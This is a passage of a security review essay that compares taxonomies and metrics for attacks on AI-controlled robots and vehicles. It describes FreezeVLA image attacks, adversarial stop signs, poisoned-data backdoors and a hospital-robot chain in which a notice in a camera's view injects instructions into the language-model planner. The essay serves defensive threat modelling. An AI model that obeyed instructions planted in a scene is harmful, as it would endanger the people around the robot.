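An attacker can also make a robot do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes altered images that leave a VLA unresponsive to its instructions. The difficulty for the attacker is that they may not know what the user will ask. The method therefore searches for the instructions under which the robot is hardest to freeze, and adjusts the image until it works for those too. In outline, it solves

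$$\min_{\delta} \max_{u} L_{\text{freeze}}(x + \delta, u),$$

where $x$ is the camera image, $\delta$ is the change to it, $u$ is the instruction and $L_{\text{freeze}}$ measures how far the model is from freezing. The attack outperformed earlier methods on three VLAs and four simulated benchmarks, and the images kept working when the instruction changed. It requires the model's parameters, and nobody had yet tried it on a physical robot when the paper appeared.

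A frozen robot arm may only fail to put a cup away, but a frozen delivery robot could be stuck in the road. Its safety timer wouldn't trip, because a frozen model could keep sending valid commands to stay still. A monitor that checks each movement for collisions would probably not intervene either.

Small errors can also be harmful if they all point the same way. Suppose that during the 7-second crossing an attack turns the robot an extra 0.1 degrees to the left in each of the 70 frames, and nothing corrects its heading. The robot ends up about 43 centimetres left of its line. If each error were equally likely to point left or right, the typical deviation would be about 6 centimetres, even though the average size of the error per frame would be the same. Liu and colleagues argue that robustness guarantees have to cover whole trajectories, because a limit on the change at each step can't describe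 drift over a long run.

### What a success rate counts

In *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, a review of 53 papers, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that researchers generally did not test at the level of the whole vehicle. They called this a critical gap and proposed shared testing tools, because each team was building similar simulations from scratch. They also warned that results can be compared only if they use the same driving scenario and calculation, since braking distance, for example, differs greatly between a motorway and a local road.

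The figures for attacks on vehicles show how much the word "success" can vary:

| Test | What counts as success | What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign attack on YOLOv2 | The detector misses the sign, averaged over distance | The model | 71.2% |
| The same attack in a simulated car at 25 mph | The car crosses the stop line | The model | 0% |
| Sign attacks on four commercial cars | The display lacks the sign when the driver needs it | Public surrogate models | 6.67% |
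| SlowTrack | The vehicle crashes | The model and control of its input images | 95% |

Ranking these attacks by the last column would be meaningless. SlowTrack has the highest rate, but its attacker needs far more access than an attacker who needs only a printer. The patterns tested on the commercial cars were designed for other models, so their low rate is little evidence of how often an attacker with the cars' own software would succeed.

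Liu and colleagues propose reporting success separately for the plan and the final state. For $N$ test tasks, with plan $p_i$, final physical state $x_i^{\text{final}}$ and attacker's goal $G_a$, they define

$$\text{P-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i \models G_a], \qquad \text{E-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i^{\text{final}} \models G_a].$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". Suppose a printed instruction changes the delivery robot's plan on 60 of 100 trips, and the parcels end up beneath the sign on 45. P-ASR is then 60% and E-ASR is 45%. E-ASR divided by P-ASR is 0.75, which roughly measures how often a changed plan leads to the result the attacker wanted.

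That ratio is less useful for attacks that bypass the planner. A forged steering message can cause a crash while the plan stays correct. P-ASR would then be zero and the ratio undefined. Checking only the final state also misses temporary harm. If an attack froze the robot in the road for 30 seconds and the robot then completed its delivery, the final state would be normal. A closed-loop test should therefore also record the most dangerous state during the run, how long it lasted and how old the robot's information was when it acted.

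The stop-sign results show why a test also needs the same runs without an attack. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline along with the attack's success at each stage, how well it still works when the view or lighting changes, whether its effects persist, and what access and effort it requires. For tests of defences, they also recommend reporting false stops, delay, the number of interventions and how often the robot recovers. Without these measures, a defence that kept the robot from ever moving could appear nearly perfect.

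They suggest testing the attack first in a simulator, then with real sensors, and finally on a real robot at low speed, with soft targets and an independent emergency stop. In the stop-sign tests, the second stage alone would not have revealed the tracker's role, because the detectors did miss many of the printed signs.

### Why the effect needs its own category

A taxonomy that records only the entry point would put very different attacks on the delivery robot in the same class. A printed pattern beside a crossing might hide a sign that the robot had already stored, slow its detector by 3 seconds or freeze its planner. All three attacks enter through perception. The first may have no effect on the robot, but the other two could leave it in the path of a car. The three also need different defences, since storing earlier detections does not help when the detector is slow.

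A false LiDAR obstacle, a frozen vision-language-action (VLA) model and a crashed GPU start in different parts of the machine, but each could stop the robot in the road. Its maker could prepare for all three with a simple backup controller that uses separate sensors and moves the robot to the nearest kerb when it is safe. An engineer who classified attacks only by entry point could easily overlook that shared defence.

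Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues partly lose this advantage because their definition of a system-level attack requires the attacker to manipulate the vehicle's environment. Some of the papers they include involve malware or poisoned training data instead. They also exclude attacks that disable a sensor without exploiting a neural network, even though these can also cause a car to hit a pedestrian. Their separate fields for the attacker's capability and the system-level result handle such cases better than the definition does.

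Outcomes may also be easier to classify consistently. The coders initially disagreed over the category for about 20 of the 228 entries in their coding sheet, and over its wording for about 80. The two result categories were not among those with the most initial disagreement.

To help assess risk, the effect category should also include "none", and researchers should record the test conditions. A stop sign attack that causes no accident at 25 mph with good brakes may cause one at 35 mph on a wet road. If researchers don't record failed attacks, a robot's maker can't tell which part of the machine prevented the accident, and might remove that part in the next redesign.

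## Combining threat catalogues for a whole robot

Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to other schemes, so a robot's maker could use several public threat lists side by side instead of finding one taxonomy that covers everything. This works if the lists together cover every step of an attack and someone can still see how the steps connect.

### Four catalogues and what they collect

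ATT&CK is the best known of these lists. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that maintains it, describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage) and techniques (their methods), "grounded in real-world observations". According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), version 20 covers company networks (Enterprise), phones (Mobile) and industrial control systems (ICS). It adds recent attacks on US water utilities and techniques that target or use AI.

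MITRE also runs ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, and EMB3D, which catalogues threats to embedded devices (the small computers inside machines). OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models.

| Catalogue | What it collects | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Techniques from real attacks on networks, phones and industrial controls | Someone logs in to the fleet's web page with a stolen password |
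| ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | A printed pattern hides a sign from the camera |
| OWASP list | Main risks of language-model applications | The planner's output reaches the motors unchecked |
| EMB3D | Threats to embedded devices, arranged by the features a device has | A visitor replaces the motor chip's firmware through a debugging port |

Together these catalogues cover much more of the robot than the NIST taxonomy does. The forged "turn right" message is outside NIST's scope but fits in the ICS part of ATT&CK, which includes unauthorised commands to machinery. The boundaries between the catalogues are unclear, though. MITRE has another list for embedded systems, ESTM, and its *Initial Access* page refers readers to ATT&CK for attacks that use a device's own accounts.

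New attacks also take time to reach a catalogue. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats to machine learning, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The 26 are recorded incidents, while many of the 55 may never have been used outside a laboratory, so the 72% that came from outside ATLAS is not the share of real attacks that ATLAS misses. The totals are approximate because a language model extracted the threats.

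### The physical world in ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), last modified in May 2026, covers physical attacks. In it, "AI Model Access" ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its data is collected. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists stickers, T-shirts, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs that degrade a sensor.

In these entries, the physical world is mainly a way to reach the model. According to MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, an attacker who interferes with data collection can perform "modified versions of attacks designed for digital access". That describes a sticker attack well, because researchers first developed the same attack on image files, but it poorly describes moving a bench so that a robot loses its way. It also doesn't help an engineer work out whether a misread sign will cause a collision, which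 depends on the tracker, the brakes and the traffic.

Finding a defence is harder than finding the attack. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files and network traffic. It has no such objects yet for either of these physical techniques, or for the ATLAS entry *Hardware*, which covers tampering with the supply of AI chips and embedded devices. An engineer who looks up a sticker attack therefore can't follow D3FEND's links to a defence.

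### Six crossings on one robot

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) combines three of these catalogues, starting from a data-flow diagram of one robot. The diagram shows the programs, the stored data, the outside parties and the information that passes between them. The robot drives on the ground and works with a nearby computer, called an edge server, which sends requests to a language model in the cloud.

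The edge server runs five programs. One takes requests from users, one turns camera images into descriptions, one assembles the prompt, one communicates with the cloud model, and an orchestrator turns the resulting plan into commands. Three data stores hold the robot's working memory, its library of skills, and its standing instructions and safety rules.

Nagaraja and colleagues drew one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. They left the cloud model outside both and treated it as an untrusted adviser, since the robot's owner controls neither its weights nor its training. They then identified six crossings where information or physical action passes between these areas and the outside. The table gives one example of each kind of threat that they discuss there:

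| Crossing | Conventional cyber threat | Adversarial machine learning | Conversational threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Stolen login | | Request worded to override the safety rules |
| Edge server and cloud model | Plan replaced on its way back | | Model returns an unsafe plan |
| External camera to edge server | Fake video feed | Altered image hides a person | Text in view that the model obeys |
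| Outside services | False map data | | Instructions hidden in a reply |
| Edge server and robot | Old command replayed | Altered sensor data | Unsafe plan passed to the robot |
| Robot and surroundings | False GPS signal | False LiDAR points | Sign that the model obeys |

At each crossing they applied STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Some of these threats apply only to certain parts of the diagram. For example, data in transit can be altered, read or blocked, while a program is open to all six. They then looked for a match for each threat in ATT&CK, ATLAS or the OWASP list.

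Repudiation was a threat at every crossing because no part of the modelled system keeps logs that would reveal tampering. After a collision, investigators couldn't tell whether an operator's request, the model's plan, a false sensor reading or an altered message caused it. One well-designed logging system could fix this for the whole machine, but an engineer working through each catalogue separately might not notice that.

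The three kinds of threat also occur at the same crossings, so dividing the work by catalogue splits the defence of a crossing that a single team could handle. The division can be arbitrary for sensor attacks. Nagaraja and colleagues file a false GPS signal under ATT&CK, as data manipulation, but false LiDAR points under ATLAS, as adversarial data. In both cases a transmitter sends a sensor a false signal, and comparing that sensor with another may defend against both attacks.

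### One sign, followed to the motors

The three attack chains in the study show what a list of separate threats leaves out. Suppose the delivery robot works in a hospital, where a ceiling camera helps it find its way, and someone puts a misleading notice in the camera's view. This follows the second chain:

| Step | What happens | Nearest catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker puts up the notice | ATLAS: physical environment access |
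| 2 | The camera sends an accurate picture to the edge server | None, unless someone also alters the video |
| 3 | Software describes the scene in words, including the words on the notice | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection |
| 4 | The cloud model reads the description beside the real task and changes its plan | OWASP: prompt injection |
| 5 | The edge server turns the plan into commands without checking that it is safe | OWASP: improper output handling |
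| 6 | The robot receives genuine commands and obeys them | None |

Suppose three teams each work from a different threat catalogue. The vision team tests whether the software misclassifies objects, and finds that it reads the notice correctly. The network team confirms that the video and the commands are authentic. The language-model team filters what users type, because users are the main source of instructions in most applications. All three teams could report that their part works while the robot drives into a restricted ward.

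They miss the step from 3 to 4, where text in the camera's image reaches the planner, which may treat it as an instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues call this cross-modal translation. Recording the whole path also shows that the attack can be stopped before step 4, by labelling the camera's text as description, or at step 5, by checking the plan.

In the first chain, a user types a harmful request, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before it reaches the motors. The attack fails if any of these three conditions is missing. In the third chain, the cloud model looks something up while reasoning, and an outside service returns a false statement, such as that obstacle avoidance is suspended in this area. This exchange happens inside the model provider's systems, so the edge server has no record of it. False content from any of the chains can also persist in the robot's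 working memory.

The evidence is strongest for the first chain, because researchers have carried out attacks like it on real robots. For the other two, Nagaraja and colleagues rely on attacks against language models that read images or use outside tools, and infer the physical part. Burbano and colleagues provide some physical evidence for the second chain, since the printed signs they tested changed the commands given to a small robotic car.

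All three chains also depend on how Nagaraja and colleagues drew the system. They conclude that no component independently checks whether a plan is safe, but that is because their diagram doesn't include one. Real robots may have such a component, and many published defences work at the point where a plan becomes an action. The finding is best read as a warning about robots built like the one in the diagram. The researchers list a test on a physical robot as future work.

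### Attacks that cross no boundary

The diagram also misses two of the six attacks on the delivery robot, because both are outside the study's scope. The researchers exclude attacks on training, such as the poisoned fine-tuning data, and leave most hardware attacks, such as the flipped bit, to a separate analysis.

The method finds the forged steering message if it arrives over the wireless link, because the message then crosses the boundary around the robot. But if the malicious program sends it from the robot's own computer, the message crosses no boundary, because the diagram shows the whole robot as one process. An analyst would need a more detailed diagram of the robot's inside to find this attack.

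They also used only the Enterprise part of ATT&CK and left out the part on industrial control systems (ICS), which is an odd choice for a machine with motors. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April had just split some ICS techniques into more specific ones, and an analyst could use them to describe a forged motor command more precisely than as "data manipulation".

### Chains that begin without an attacker

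*From bits to atoms* covers more kinds of chain in less detail. It divides a robot into four layers (physical parts, system software, algorithms, and cloud services and data) and follows three examples through them. In the first, a false laser pulse makes the machine detect an obstacle that isn't there, and it brakes. In the second, an unauthorised program sends a speed command that pushes the motors beyond their safe limits. In the third, poisoned training data plants a backdoor that a particular scene later activates.

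The survey then describes six composite chains by their entry point, propagation path, coupling interface, physical consequence, and stealth or persistence. Most of these match items in Liu and colleagues' tuple, but the coupling interface is a useful addition. It is the point where one part of the robot accepts another part's output as valid, and it is often the best place for a check. One example is the moment when a downloaded update becomes the software that drives the wheels.

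Fog or a dirty lens can start the same sequence of failures as a false laser pulse. In either case the planner receives wrong information about the street, so checking that information may help against both. A company that catalogues accidents and attacks separately could pay for the same defence twice, or go without it because each department assumes the other has bought it.

A compromise doesn't always pass through every link in an attack chain. In one study that the survey cites, backdoors that produced output in the robot's command format survived translation into ROS 2 commands, while backdoors in ordinary language did not reliably do so. An engineer therefore has to test each link in a chain drawn on a diagram. *From bits to atoms* calls its own three examples "illustrative rather than taxonomic".

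### Scores for three humanoids

A long list of possible attacks does little to help someone decide what to fix first. In the humanoid study mentioned earlier, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici tried to quantify such a list. They arranged the 39 attacks and 35 defences in seven layers: physical, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, application and social interface. The social layer has no obvious counterpart in the other catalogues. In one experiment they cite, researchers used a Pepper robot to get every participant to plug in an unknown USB device.

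Each attack $i$ has a severity $\omega_i$, which is its estimated likelihood multiplied by its impact. For each defence $j$, the assessors estimate how well it works against that attack, $\gamma_{ij}$, and how fully the robot implements it, $\mu_j$. The protection against the attack, and the robot's overall score, are then

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{35}(1 - \gamma_{ij}\mu_j), \qquad \text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i \omega_i \kappa_i}{\sum_i \omega_i},$$

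where the sums leave out attacks that can't apply to that robot. Digit scored 79.5%, G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%.

The product assumes that defences fail independently. Suppose five defences each have an effectiveness of 0.25, which Surve and colleagues define as minimal and often indirect. Their combined effectiveness is $1 - 0.75^5 = 0.76$, slightly more than that of one defence rated 0.75, which reliably stops the attack under most conditions. If all five relied on the same stolen certificate, their true combined effectiveness would be much closer to 0.25.

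To test the scores, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with inputs varied at random by up to 25%. The results moved by only about 3 to 4 percentage points, which they take to confirm that the measurements are robust. But random errors largely cancel out. In a plain average of 39 numbers with independent errors of up to 25%, the typical error is about 2%. If the assessors overrated every defence by 25%, the errors would not cancel, and the test would not detect them.

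The scales also move in steps of 0.25, so if two experts differ by one step on a half-implemented defence, their scores differ by 50%. If scores are varied by a percentage, a score of zero stays at zero. This matters because the assessment relied on public datasheets, official documents and an assumed standard deployment, so a well-protected robot could get a low score if its maker says little about security. The likelihoods are also uncertain, given the lack of major documented attacks on humanoids.

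A layer's score measures how much its defences help against all 39 attacks, rather than how well they protect the layer itself. G1 EDU's application layer can therefore be its strength even though one of the robot's listed weaknesses is unauthorised access to its programming interface, which is an attack on that layer.

The study also calculates how attacks spread between layers. It scores the risk of a path by multiplying the strength of each link, the severity of the attack and the share that each layer's defences fail to stop. The reported finding that short paths dominate is guaranteed by this formula, because every extra step multiplies the result by a number no greater than one. A three-step path can therefore never score higher than the two-step path it contains. A real attack, however, could become more dangerous as it spreads, for instance when a wrong position estimate reaches the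 motors.

Digit has the best overall score, but its spreading risk on one path is 0.113, compared with 0.078 for the example given for Pepper. Surve and colleagues warn against ranking robots with different abilities, because a simpler robot may score well just because it has fewer parts to attack. The numbers are more useful inside one company, where the same people can score a robot before and after a change and debate the inputs they disagree on.

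### Rules that start from the whole vehicle

Car makers already have to consider the whole vehicle. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks during development, in production and after sale, and that it has assessed them for each vehicle type. The regulation covers road vehicles such as cars, vans and lorries, so it would not normally apply to a pavement delivery robot.

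ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from the same year, sets out how to make such an assessment. *From bits to atoms* groups it with STRIDE as a form of threat modelling. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe the possible damage, and rate its effect on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They also trace the paths by which an attacker could cause the damage and rate how feasible each path is. They must therefore consider the physical consequence and the path to it, which the machine-learning taxonomies mostly leave out.

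The regulation's annex lists example threats, including forged messages, compromised updates and manipulated sensor information, such as a reading altered by a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. It has no entry for poisoned training data, adversarial images or instructions that a model reads in a scene. The standard gives a procedure and leaves engineers to identify the threats.

A car maker could still list a sticker on a stop sign as a way to cause the damage "enters a junction without stopping", but only if someone on the team knows that such stickers exist. ATLAS can help engineers who have never worked on machine learning think of such attacks. The vehicle procedure covers what happens to the car, which ATLAS does not.

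### A single taxonomy or a model of each machine

Nagaraja and colleagues regard a unified taxonomy for robots with language models as an open research problem, and *From bits to atoms* takes a similar view of attacks that cross layers. With a shared set of categories, two companies could compare incidents, and researchers could count attacks without translating between surveys that put the same backdoor in different categories.

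But a list that covered passwords, lasers, prompts and memory chips would be enormous, and its maintainers would have to keep up with several fields at once. MITRE released major versions of ATT&CK in April and October 2026, and the October version added AI techniques, which ATT&CK had mostly left to ATLAS. A robot maker that had assigned one team to each catalogue would now have to divide the work between those teams again.

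For anyone building or protecting a robot, it seems better to model each machine and borrow from several catalogues. Practitioners already mix catalogues. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of an ATLAS case study, MITRE's own testers combined a valid account and ordinary code execution with machine-learning attacks to fool a commercial face-recognition service. The maker needs one record for each attack, with its entry point, path and physical effect, and can attach the catalogue numbers to the steps. If MITRE renumbers a technique, the recorded path to the motors stays the same.

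The method also works fairly well when the design changes. Nagaraja and colleagues note that if the maker moves the language model from the cloud onto the robot, two of the six crossings merge and the threats to the network link between them disappear. The engineers then redraw the diagram and repeat the analysis without redefining any category.

The results depend on who draws the diagram, which makes them hard to compare between companies. If one team drew the robot as a single box and another drew each program inside it, only the second would find the malicious program that publishes "turn right". Nagaraja and colleagues report no second analysis by an independent team, so nobody knows how closely two teams would agree.
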